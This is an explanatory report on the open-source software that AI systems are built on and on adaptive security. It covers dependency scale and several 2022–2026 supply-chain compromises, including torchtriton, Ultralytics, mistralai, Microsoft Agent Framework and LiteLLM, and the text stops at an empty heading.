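# Adaptive Security for AI Systems and the Screening of the Open-Source Software They Are Built On

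## What are AI systems built from, and what does adaptive security mean?

An AI system, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions, consists of a trained model and a lot of ordinary software around it. Much of that software is open source, meaning that its developers publish the code and let anyone reuse it for free. A company that builds a chatbot therefore runs code written by many people it has never dealt with, and an attacker who alters one widely used component, or finds a flaw in it, can attack everyone who runs it. Screening means checking these components before use and again whenever they change. Adaptive security is the wider practice of continually revising defences using evidence about threats and failures.

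### From one answer back to the data

Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot how much parental leave she can take. The chatbot is an application that a developer probably wrote with an orchestration library, which gathers documents, assembles the text for the model (the prompt) and passes results from one step to the next. LangChain is a common choice. The application would search the staff handbook, perhaps using FAISS, a library that finds passages close in meaning to a question, and add the best passages to the prompt.

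The application then has to connect to a model. Companies that use several AI providers often send their requests through an AI gateway, a program that gives developers one way to call all the providers and holds the keys to the company's accounts. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that supports more than 100 models, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started*. A company can't inspect the software beyond this point if an outside provider runs the model, but it can inspect a good deal more if it runs an open model on its own machines.

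In that case the gateway passes the request to a serving engine, which keeps the model in the memory of graphics chips and computes answers for many users at once. One such engine, vLLM, began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has over 2,000 contributors, according to its maintainers. Version 0.34.0 included 1,061 changes from 412 people, according to the project's home page, *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*. Anyone who had reviewed the previous version line by line would need to read all of those changes to bring the review up to date.

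The engine loads a model file, which holds the numbers (weights) that training produced. The usual format is safetensors, which is now the default on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a safetensors file as a short header followed by raw numbers, and explains that its designers wanted a format that could not run code when someone opened it.

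The model file is produced with a training framework, such as PyTorch, which adjusts the weights as the model works through its examples. vLLM also relies on PyTorch when answering questions. The PyTorch Foundation describes PyTorch as vLLM's common interface to chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon. A bad PyTorch release could therefore affect both the machines that train a model and the machines that serve it. Other tools prepare the data before training. Apache Kafka carries raw data in, Apache Spark cleans it, Label Studio helps people label it, and Hugging Face's Tokenizers library cuts text into the fragments that a model processes.

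All of this runs on general-purpose software that has little to do with AI. Containerd runs programs in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, and Prometheus collects measurements from running systems. Since April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation has hosted PyTorch, vLLM, safetensors, Ray, DeepSpeed and Helion, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

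### How much code that comes to

vLLM needs PyTorch to run, so PyTorch is a dependency of vLLM. A dependency is direct if the developer names it and transitive if another dependency needs it. Transitive dependencies are installed along with the direct ones, often without anyone looking at the list.

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure all the open-source software that AI systems are built on. They listed the tasks an AI system requires, from collecting data to monitoring, and used a language model to help propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an engineering blog from an AI laboratory, documented its use in production. That left 48 projects, each fixed at a particular released version. They then used each programming language's standard package tools to find every project's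 dependencies.

The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects' own code runs to 82.6 million lines, and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Operators who choose these projects therefore also take on nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. General-purpose infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines, so a company that screened only the parts described as "AI" would miss most of its stack.

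No company necessarily runs all 48 projects, and a different but equally defensible selection would give a different total. In other respects the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for C and C++ components and left out links that arise only while software is running, such as a job's use of a graphics driver.

More importantly, a count of packages measures exposure, but risk also depends on how likely each package is to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 11,508 packages had a one in 10,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^11,508, or about 68%. With a chance of one in a million per package, it would be about 1%. The package count doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth. Packages also aren't independent, since one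 stolen account may control dozens of them. Line counts are an even weaker guide to risk, because a tiny package that runs on every developer's laptop may matter more than a million lines that a company never executes. The figures do show that there is too much code for people to read all of it, so any workable screening has to be largely automatic and has to identify which code people should examine.

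### How a new version reaches its users

Developers usually take components from a registry, a public service that distributes packages. PyPI serves Python, the main language of AI work, and npm serves JavaScript. A model hub such as Hugging Face distributes trained models and their files. When a developer asks for a package, an installer fetches it and its dependencies from the registry.

The project's release pipeline, at the other end, is the set of automated steps that test, build, sign and publish each new version. The pipeline commonly proves to the registry that it may publish for the project by using an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. Anyone who copies the token can use it too. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that pipelines hold credentials for package registries, model registries and live systems, which makes them valuable targets for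 attackers.

Hashes and signatures help users check that they have the right file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. Developers can pin a dependency by recording its exact version and hash, and the installer will then refuse a file that does not match. A signature also ties the file to a key. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact file.

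A hash can show that a file has not changed, and a signature can show whose key approved it, but neither shows whether the code is safe. An attacker who controls the release pipeline can get a harmful file signed with the genuine key. For trained models, the file's hash also gives no information about how the model was trained, which is one of several structural gaps that Cesarano and Monperrus identify.

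### Honest flaws and deliberate harm

Components can endanger their users through vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that an attacker can exploit, and through malicious releases, which are published versions that someone has deliberately made harmful. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an example of each from the AI stack.

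The vulnerability was in a LangChain feature for doing arithmetic. The feature used a Python function that executes any code it receives, so attackers could run their own code on the machine. The LangChain developers had meant no harm. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-29374.

In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch's nightly test builds, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Python's installer prioritized the copy on PyPI, so people who thought they were installing PyTorch's component got the attacker's program. It collected usernames, network addresses, system settings and files from their home directories and sent them out.

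A check that catches one of these problems can miss the other. Vulnerability scanners compare the versions a company has installed with a catalogue of known flaws, so a scanner would have flagged the faulty LangChain once its flaw was listed, but it would have missed torchtriton on the day it appeared because there was no entry for it yet. A pinned hash would have rejected the false torchtriton because it differed from the real file, but accepted the flawed LangChain because it was exactly what its developers had published. If a harmful version comes out as the genuine project's next release, there is no earlier hash to compare it with, so someone has to examine what the new code contains or does.

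The remedies also differ. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is to install the corrected version, or to switch off the affected feature until there is one. Deleting a malicious package only stops further damage. Developers often keep access tokens in the settings and files that torchtriton collected, so a company that had run it would need to replace every secret the affected machine could read.

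### Adaptive security as a loop

Adaptive security can be described as a loop with five parts: anticipating attacks, preventing them, detecting the ones that get through, responding, and revising the defences afterwards. For example, a company that wants to avoid an attack like torchtriton anticipates that strangers may register the names of its internal packages. It prevents the attack by setting its installers to download those packages only from its own server. To detect attacks that still get through, it watches for build machines that contact unfamiliar addresses. If one does, the company responds by disconnecting the machine and replacing its tokens. It then investigates why its controls let the package in, and revises them.

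The last step makes the security adaptive. It matters most against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows which defences are in place and designs the attack around them. A rule that worked well last year may stop working because it has become common knowledge.

The best-known early use of the phrase "adaptive security" is in *Designing an Adaptive Security Architecture for Protection From Advanced Attacks* (2014) by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Gartner argued that businesses relied too heavily on blocking attacks and should assume that intruders were already inside. It proposed twelve capabilities in four groups: preventive, detective, retrospective (investigating and repairing) and predictive. Companies would use intelligence about new attacks to improve prevention and detection. Gartner also recommended testing a proposed change on stored records before adopting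 it, to see what it would miss and how many false alarms it would raise.

Its advice to spend less on prevention suits open-source components less well. A malicious package can copy a machine's secrets within seconds of running, and an alert an hour later cannot undo the theft. Detection is still necessary, but keeping such a package out matters much more than detecting it quickly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "adaptive" a more official meaning in its Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) describes four tiers of rigour in managing security risk: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. Organisations at the third tier have formal policies and update them regularly. At the fourth, an organisation also adapts its practices using "lessons learned and predictive indicators", and acts on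 real-time or near real-time information about the risks in the products it acquires and uses. NIST encourages moving up a tier where risks or legal mandates are greater, or where the benefit justifies the cost, but it does not urge every organisation to reach the top.

The tier describes an organisation, so a company does not reach it by buying a product labelled "adaptive". NIST also calls its account of the tiers notional and attaches no measurement to them, which leaves a company a lot of room to judge itself adaptive. A better test would be whether the company can identify a control it changed because of a particular failure, and show evidence that the new version works better.

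### Where screening fits

Screening belongs mainly to the anticipating and preventing parts of the loop. The first half of screening is assessing the authenticity and integrity of software before acquiring and using it, which is one of the outcomes in NIST's framework. The second half is checking again when something changes, which is most of the work for a component like vLLM. It corresponds to a separate outcome on monitoring suppliers and their products for as long as the relationship lasts.

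The framework's language of suppliers, contracts and due diligence doesn't quite fit open source. The author of a transitive dependency may be a volunteer who has signed nothing and does not know that the company exists. A company can't practically interview 11,508 such people, so it has to rely on evidence from the packages themselves: their code and behaviour, release history, signatures, and provenance records (signed statements of how a file was built and from what source). It also needs an inventory, a machine-readable list of the components in each product. Without one, when the company learns of a malicious release, it has to search every machine to find out who installed it.

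NIST has begun to adapt the framework to AI. In a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems have a larger supply chain than most software, and that organisations may need to update their security strategy more often because the risks change so fast. They hold that the methods of checking authenticity and integrity stay the same but become more important, since buyers can see so little of the inside of third-party tools. That seems right for code but is harder to accept for model weights, because a hash can establish so little about training. The comment period closed in January 2026, and NIST is reviewing the comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which now uses "Super Intelligence" where the draft has "Artificial Intelligence".

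## How do open-source components expose an AI system to attack?

A developer who installs a package assumes that its name leads to the right project, that the project's pipeline builds what is in the source code, and that nobody else can publish under that name. Each of these assumptions has failed for at least one AI package since 2022, and each failure led to a malicious release. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws in legitimate releases, and several serious flaws in AI software are in how it controls who can send it code to run.

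### A public name that hid a private one

PyTorch had not registered the name of its torchtriton component on PyPI, so in December 2022 an attacker could register it without breaking into anything. According to PyTorch's notice, the nightly test builds pulled in the attacker's package from 25 to 30 December.

The attack exposed people who installed a PyTorch nightly build on Linux with pip, Python's standard installer, on those days. The stable version was unaffected. The harmful program ran only when someone's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so it probably took data from fewer machines than it was installed on. The losses could still be serious, because the program copied SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory.

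PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that no one else could claim the name. This protected only that name, and every other company with private packages had to register its own. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, reported that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The owners of the affected machines couldn't confirm the deletion, so they had to replace their keys.

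### A genuine pipeline with a poisoned cache

In December 2024, users of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for recognising objects in images, installed harmful releases from the genuine project. The project built its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs release steps automatically. According to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), the attacker first exploited a template injection flaw, in which a workflow treats text from an outsider as part of its own commands. The attacker then tampered with the build cache, which stores prepared files so that the pipeline doesn't have to start from scratch each time.

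The harmful code entered during the build, so a careful reader of the source code on GitHub would have missed it. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), investigators narrowed down the entry point using the project's signed publishing records. These showed that the first harmful releases had come through the normal workflow, so the attacker could only have got in through the source code or the build. The records were accurate, but they didn't protect users because the project's own pipeline had produced the harmful files.

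Removing a malicious release does not clean the system that built it. Version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics, which contained malicious code, stayed on PyPI for about twelve hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Three and a half hours after it was removed, the same workflow released version 8.3.42, which also contained malicious code and stayed up for an hour.

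On 7 December the attacker published two more versions by a different route. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, in which a named pipeline proves its identity to PyPI and receives a short-lived credential for uploads. But PyPI also lets older access tokens keep working, and the workflow could still read one that nobody had revoked. Anyone who looked could have seen that the new versions had no publishing record and no matching activity in the source repository, but installation tools did not yet check for these signs, and version 8.3.45 stayed up for about eight hours.

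Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) reported in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that all four releases installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. Mining uses a lot of processing power, which people tend to notice. Nguyen and colleagues describe how developers of other projects that used the library, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, detected the mining and raised the alarm. The main discussion grew to more than 150 interactions. A program that copied a few keys and then exited would have been much harder for those developers to notice.

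### Publishing rights that spread by themselves

The Ultralytics attacker had to work on one project at a time, but a worm spreads between projects on its own. It steals a developer's credentials, uses them to publish infected versions of other packages, and infects more developers when they install those versions. In May 2026, a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud spread this way through npm and reached two PyPI packages, including mistralai, the Python library for calling the French company Mistral's models.

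LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the worm compromised over 170 npm packages. SafeDep, a security company, counts over 400 npm package versions, which is compatible because the worm often published several versions of a package. Mistral, for example, had three npm packages with three bad versions each. Other victims included TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, the automation company UiPath, and guardrails-ai, a library for checking what models produce.

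Mistral (2026) traced its own case to the TanStack compromise. An affected developer device was involved, and the investigation found no impact on the company's wider infrastructure. The npm copies were available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May until 01:53 the next morning, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735* (2026). They were harmless because the malicious code depended on a file that didn't exist. But for about three hours on 12 May, anyone who installed the PyPI copy, version 2.4.6, on Linux and then imported the library started a hidden program that collected credentials.

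OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, goes further than Mistral's description, reporting that the malware steals credentials and then spreads to every package it can reach. If the entry is right, a company that ran version 2.4.6 should replace its own secrets and also check the packages it publishes.

Mistral, like Ultralytics, had a safer publishing method, but the attacker bypassed it. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) records that the project's normal pipeline used Trusted Publishing, but version 2.4.6 had no matching tag, commit or release run. That would fit an upload with a token stolen from the developer's device, though Mistral's advisory does not describe the upload. Trusted Publishing keeps attackers out only if the project also removes the other ways of publishing.

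LiteLLM's gateway supports Mistral's models, but this attack did not affect it because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not import the mistralai library. Writing that code took the developers some effort, but it left their users with one less package that an attacker could compromise.

### The agent-framework releases

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of its agent-framework package on PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a same-day analysis for Wiz, reports that version 1.26.1 was published at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the exposure ended at roughly 21:20, after about 45 minutes.

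The harmful program could run without anyone using the framework. The package added a file of a kind that Python processes whenever it starts, so running an automated test or any other Python program in the same environment was enough to trigger it. The program collected passwords and access tokens, especially those for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for build systems. The application kept working normally because the package still installed the genuine core of the framework. Uninstalling the package with pip would run the program again, because pip starts Python, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, which drew on findings from JFrog, a software company.

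Download figures give a rough estimate of how many people this reached. Aikido gives about 190,000 downloads a month, which averages 264 an hour, or about 200 in 45 minutes. The true number could be lower, because some of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions, which were safe, or higher, because the attack fell in the American working afternoon, when traffic may have been above average. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free web service that accepts at most 100 requests per address, and Read confirmed that it had captured no more than 50. The program ran each time Python started, so one machine could send several requests, and the attackers may well have received data from fewer than 50 machines.

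That is a small number for such a popular package, but it's a poor measure of the damage because a build server may hold credentials for a whole company's cloud systems, and a single captured request could contain all of them. It's also unclear how much of the theft worked. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that one of the program's requests for a new Azure DevOps token was malformed and would have failed, although an existing token could still have leaked by another path.

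On 25 November, Microsoft confirmed that both versions were unauthorised and contained a program for stealing credentials, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports. Only the agent-framework meta-package, which mainly installs the framework's other packages, was affected. Microsoft advised users to rebuild the affected environments and renew any credentials that might have leaked. It also closed the project's GitHub repository as a precaution and gave no date for reopening it.

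How the attacker got in is less clear. Read found no 1.26.1 release in the repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Genuine releases came as two files, with a core package of the same version, whereas 1.26.1 was a single file that relied on the older core. This suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly, but it does not show how they got the access to do so. The cause was still unconfirmed when KBY Technologies wrote on 22 November. Its report notes that the second malicious version appeared after the first clean-up, so the attacker could evidently still publish.

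### Mistakes that attackers exploit

An accidental flaw usually lasts much longer than a malicious release, because it stays in every copy of the software until someone finds it and users update. LangChain, the orchestration library, had such a flaw in its code for saving and restoring objects. Microsoft (2026) explains that LangChain uses a reserved label to recognise its own saved objects, and that the code failed to neutralise this label when it appeared in data from a user. An attacker who could insert the label could therefore make LangChain treat ordinary data as a saved object and rebuild it. The developers corrected the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package.

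Updating LangChain fixes the problem there, but not in other projects that have copied the faulty code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described such a case, which it called ShadowMQ. Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running models, used Python's pickle format to rebuild objects from messages it received over a network. Pickle data can run code as it loads, which also makes some model files dangerous. Meta corrected this in October 2024 by switching to a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly the same mistake in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, SGLang and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's developers had noted in a code comment that they adapted the file from vLLM.

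Copied code doesn't appear in a list of dependencies. A company that heard about the Llama Stack flaw and found no Llama Stack in its inventory could have concluded that it was safe while running the same code in another serving engine. Nvidia and Modular released fixes, and vLLM changed its default to a newer engine without the flaw. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have needed to reach the engine's internal messaging channel, which a well-configured network keeps private.

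A long dispute over Ray centres on who can reach a component. Ray spreads Python work across many machines and is common in AI training. In 2023 security researchers reported that anyone who could reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs could run a program on the cluster without logging in, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed this as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, disputed that it was a vulnerability. It argued that Ray is meant to run the code users submit, and it had told operators in the documentation to keep clusters inside a trusted network. On this view, operators who exposed the interface to the internet had made the mistake, and the interface didn't need fixing.

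The argument reasonably describes Ray's design, and a database or an internal file server may be equally unsafe on the open internet. But it depends on operators knowing about the design and configuring their networks correctly, and many did not. Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had used the open interface since at least September 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and copy credentials on hundreds of clusters. The "disputed" label may have made matters worse, since some scanners omit disputed entries. In November 2025 Oligo described a new campaign that used Ray's features to spread between clusters, and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

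Ray's developers added token authentication in version 2.52 that same month but left it off by default. This gives operators a remedy but doesn't settle whether the original design was a flaw. That question matters less for screening than the fact, accepted by both sides, that an exposed Ray cluster without authentication will run a stranger's code. ComfyUI has had a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues quote a developer's warning that users had exposed more than 1,000 copies of ComfyUI to the internet by choosing a setting they didn't understand.

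Langflow lets people build AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, some of which contain Python code. Without logging in, an attacker could run code through the feature that checked whether submitted code was valid. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in version 1.3.0 in the spring of 2025. In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In March 2026 attackers began exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, within about a day of its disclosure. It also let people run code without logging in, but it was in a different part of Langflow, so users who had installed only the first fix were still exposed.

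### What developers report

Famous incidents are a biased sample of what goes wrong, because routine problems rarely make the news. Nguyen and colleagues studied what developers of AI projects report from day to day. They started with 687,653 models on Hugging Face that had at least one download and one "like" in January 2025. By following links in the models' descriptions, they found 8,972 connections with projects on GitHub. After removing posts by automated accounts, they had about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites.

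Only about 1% of these posts contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability". Nguyen and colleagues therefore labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise the rest. The model classified about 14% of all posts as related to security, which together with the hand-labelled ones made a collection of 312,868. They then read a sample of 753 posts closely and identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. A post could count towards several kinds.

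About 84% of the issues in the sample were of types that a security team would recognise from other kinds of software. The researchers recorded 945 issues with systems and software and 339 with external tools and packages, compared with 164 with models and 77 with data. Problems with dependencies appeared in 24% of the posts, most often because a project relied on an outdated package with a known vulnerability. Unsafe loading of files, mainly in the pickle format, came up 85 times.

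The solutions were split even more unevenly than the issues. Developers proposed 658 for software and tool problems, about one for every two issues, and only 39 for models and data, about one for every six. These ratios are rough because issues and solutions don't match one to one. Still, they fit the general pattern that developers can update a faulty library but often have to work around a faulty model.

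However, the study defines security issues very broadly. It includes accidental conditions that make a system unavailable, so the largest group, with 325 cases, consists of incompatible files and libraries that cause crashes, which many security teams would call bugs. Excluding them lowers the share of software and tool issues only slightly, to 80%, but would reduce the total number of "security" posts by an unknown and possibly large amount.

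The classifier also labeled some posts as security-related when they weren't. The researchers discarded 116 of these, or 13.3% of the posts they examined, while drawing their sample. Only 18 of the 100 posts used to test the classifier concerned security, so one more missed post would have lowered the share of security posts it found by more than five percentage points. The sample took roughly equal numbers of posts from GitHub and Hugging Face, although GitHub accounts for about 97% of the collection. The combined percentages therefore give Hugging Face far more weight than its share of the collection.

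Nguyen and colleagues emphasize a steep rise in security posts, which reached 83,561 on GitHub in 2024 and grew almost tenfold on Hugging Face between 2022 and 2024. But these are raw counts from a period when the number of AI projects and users also grew very fast, and Hugging Face only introduced its discussion feature in late 2022. The paper also stresses that just 320 of the 312,868 posts, about one in a thousand, were linked to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Someone who watches only the catalogue will therefore miss most of what developers discuss. That doesn't mean the catalogue is missing 99.9% of the flaws, because many posts describe crashes or configuration problems that would never qualify for an entry, and many others may concern the same flaw.

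### Are AI stacks worse than other software?

There are plausible reasons to expect more trouble in AI stacks. They keep many credentials in one place. An AI gateway, for example, holds the keys to many providers, and the agent-framework malware searched for OpenAI and Hugging Face tokens along with cloud passwords. AI stacks also run on expensive graphics chips, which attackers can use to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, as they did on Ray clusters. New versions come out often, so a company that always installs the latest one gives attackers more opportunities. Many of the projects are also young. Microsoft introduced Agent Framework only in October 2025, so outsiders have had little time to find its mistakes.

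None of this is unique to AI. Build servers for all kinds of software hold cloud credentials, and Endor Labs, a security company that KBY Technologies cites, judged that the agent-framework malware was aimed mainly at automated build systems. The attackers might have used much the same program in a package unrelated to AI, such as one for processing invoices.

Similar attacks have also hit packages that are not specific to AI. Earlier in 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for managing long-running workflows, within 35 minutes. As in the agent-framework case, Microsoft's repository had no matching releases, according to StepSecurity. Durabletask has over 400,000 downloads a month, about twice as many as agent-framework. Read found no link between the two attacks. Attackers also used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, and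 PyPI (2026) reported that the same route led to malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Mini Shai-Hulud reached Mistral through a toolkit for building websites.

The available evidence doesn't establish that AI packages are attacked, or contain serious flaws, more often than comparable software. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group, and a list of well-known attacks can't replace one, because security companies have commercial reasons to investigate and publicise anything to do with AI. A fair comparison would match AI packages with others of similar popularity, age and release frequency, and count the incidents per package per year in each group.

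There is a stronger case that compromised AI components cause more harm per incident, at least for components such as gateways and cluster managers, because anyone who takes one over gets many keys or a lot of computing power at once. Even then, the harm depends mainly on what the machine can access, so an ordinary logging library on a server that holds every provider's keys deserves more scrutiny than an AI library on a laptop that holds none.

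## What happened when LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026?

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway, in March 2026 and again in October. In March they used a stolen token to upload the files directly to PyPI. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline, partly so that a stolen token would no longer be enough to publish a release. In October an attacker took over the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

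### Why thieves want a gateway's keys

LiteLLM keeps all of a gateway's provider keys in one database, so a single break-in exposes every account, according to the Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). A thief can easily profit from the keys by running expensive models that are billed to the owner, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking.

Thieves can get into some gateways without tampering with LiteLLM's releases. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet accepted a default master key or required no authentication. A malicious release is more dangerous because it also reaches properly configured gateways on private networks.

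People and automated systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reported finding it in 36% of cloud environments, though Wiz presumably counted its customers' environments, which may not be typical. Some users get LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools can install it as a transitive dependency. LiteLLM warned in March that people could have received the malicious versions that way.

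### March: a way in through a security scanner

LiteLLM's release pipeline used Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP altered Trivy and obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the altered scanner.

Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that TeamPCP emerged in late 2025 and has since put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools and extorted victims. Krebs quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who described a cycle much like Mini Shai-Hulud's, in which the group uses credentials stolen through one tool to alter the next.

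Akamai (2026) traced the attack on Trivy to a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. TeamPCP exploited the workflow to steal an access token, which it used about three weeks later, on 19 March. The campaign then moved through npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and Checkmarx, another security company. It reached LiteLLM on 24 March and telnyx three days later, according to Datadog Security Labs.

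In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identified three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so the pipeline used the altered version. All the steps ran in one environment, so the scanner could read whatever the publishing step could. That environment also held long-lived credentials for PyPI and for the registries that distribute LiteLLM's Docker images (ready-to-run containers). Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented TeamPCP from getting the PyPI token.

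The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360 (2026). They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code in the PyPI files but not in the source on GitHub. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway, while the code in 1.82.8 could run whenever Python started.

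The attackers made a mistake that caused the second version to keep starting new processes until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). A crash on their own system led researchers at the company FutureSearch to discover the malware at 11:48. Callum McMahon, who reported it to PyPI, used the AI model Claude to help confirm that the package was malicious and decide what to do (Willison, 2026).

The attackers then tried to slow the response. Integrity360 reports that at 12:44 they flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack with automated comments and used maintainers' accounts to close it as "not planned". Anyone who checked the discussion could have mistaken the report for a false alarm.

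### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM said the compromised package was available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gave at least two hours, and Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) gave approximately three, with PyPI quarantining the package at about 13:38. PyPI put it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI acted on it 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

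PyPI's figure is the best, because PyPI ran the registry and carried out the quarantine. The 40-minute figure also conflicts with other evidence. Forty minutes from 10:39 would have ended at 11:19, about half an hour before FutureSearch discovered the malware. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions combined would have had only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes.

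The difference mattered to companies trying to find out whether they had installed the package. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the files. But it also published scripts from the community for searching build records, and by default the GitHub script covered only jobs that started before 12:44. According to PyPI's figures, the malicious versions remained available for nearly half an hour after that, so a company that ran the script unchanged could have missed some affected builds.

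PyPI used the download count to estimate how many users pin LiteLLM. At the weekly average of 1,700 installs a minute, people would have installed it about 258,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, so PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of installs took the latest version. This is a rough estimate because it applies a weekly average to one Tuesday morning. It also doesn't give the number of victims, since a single build server may download the same package many times a day.

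LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned dependencies and did not rely on the malicious PyPI packages.

### Victims and arrests

At least one company, Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, has said it was the target of a cyberattack tied to the March compromise of LiteLLM. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) cites a TechCrunch story of 31 March for this.

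Estimates of the total are much larger and less certain. On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published an analysis of stolen data that the attackers had left in public. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that it covered more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials. A company's name in the data doesn't establish that anyone later broke into its systems.

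The number of pipelines is also hard to reconcile with PyPI's count. If people downloaded the malicious versions about 119,000 times, most of the 434,000 pipelines can't have fetched them directly from PyPI. Some may have used a copy that their company had stored. The count may also include pipelines that stolen credentials could reach, or data from other parts of TeamPCP's campaign. Press reports on the whole campaign give a lower figure for organisations. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts it at more than 1,000. The two figures may measure different things, since a company's credentials can be exposed without the thieves ever using them.

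On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Some of the group's victims had also faced extortion, according to a July FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

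Even if the police have the right people, the arrests may not have removed the threat. Krebs notes that the source code for the third version of the group's Shai-Hulud worm appeared online in May, so others could have copied it.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

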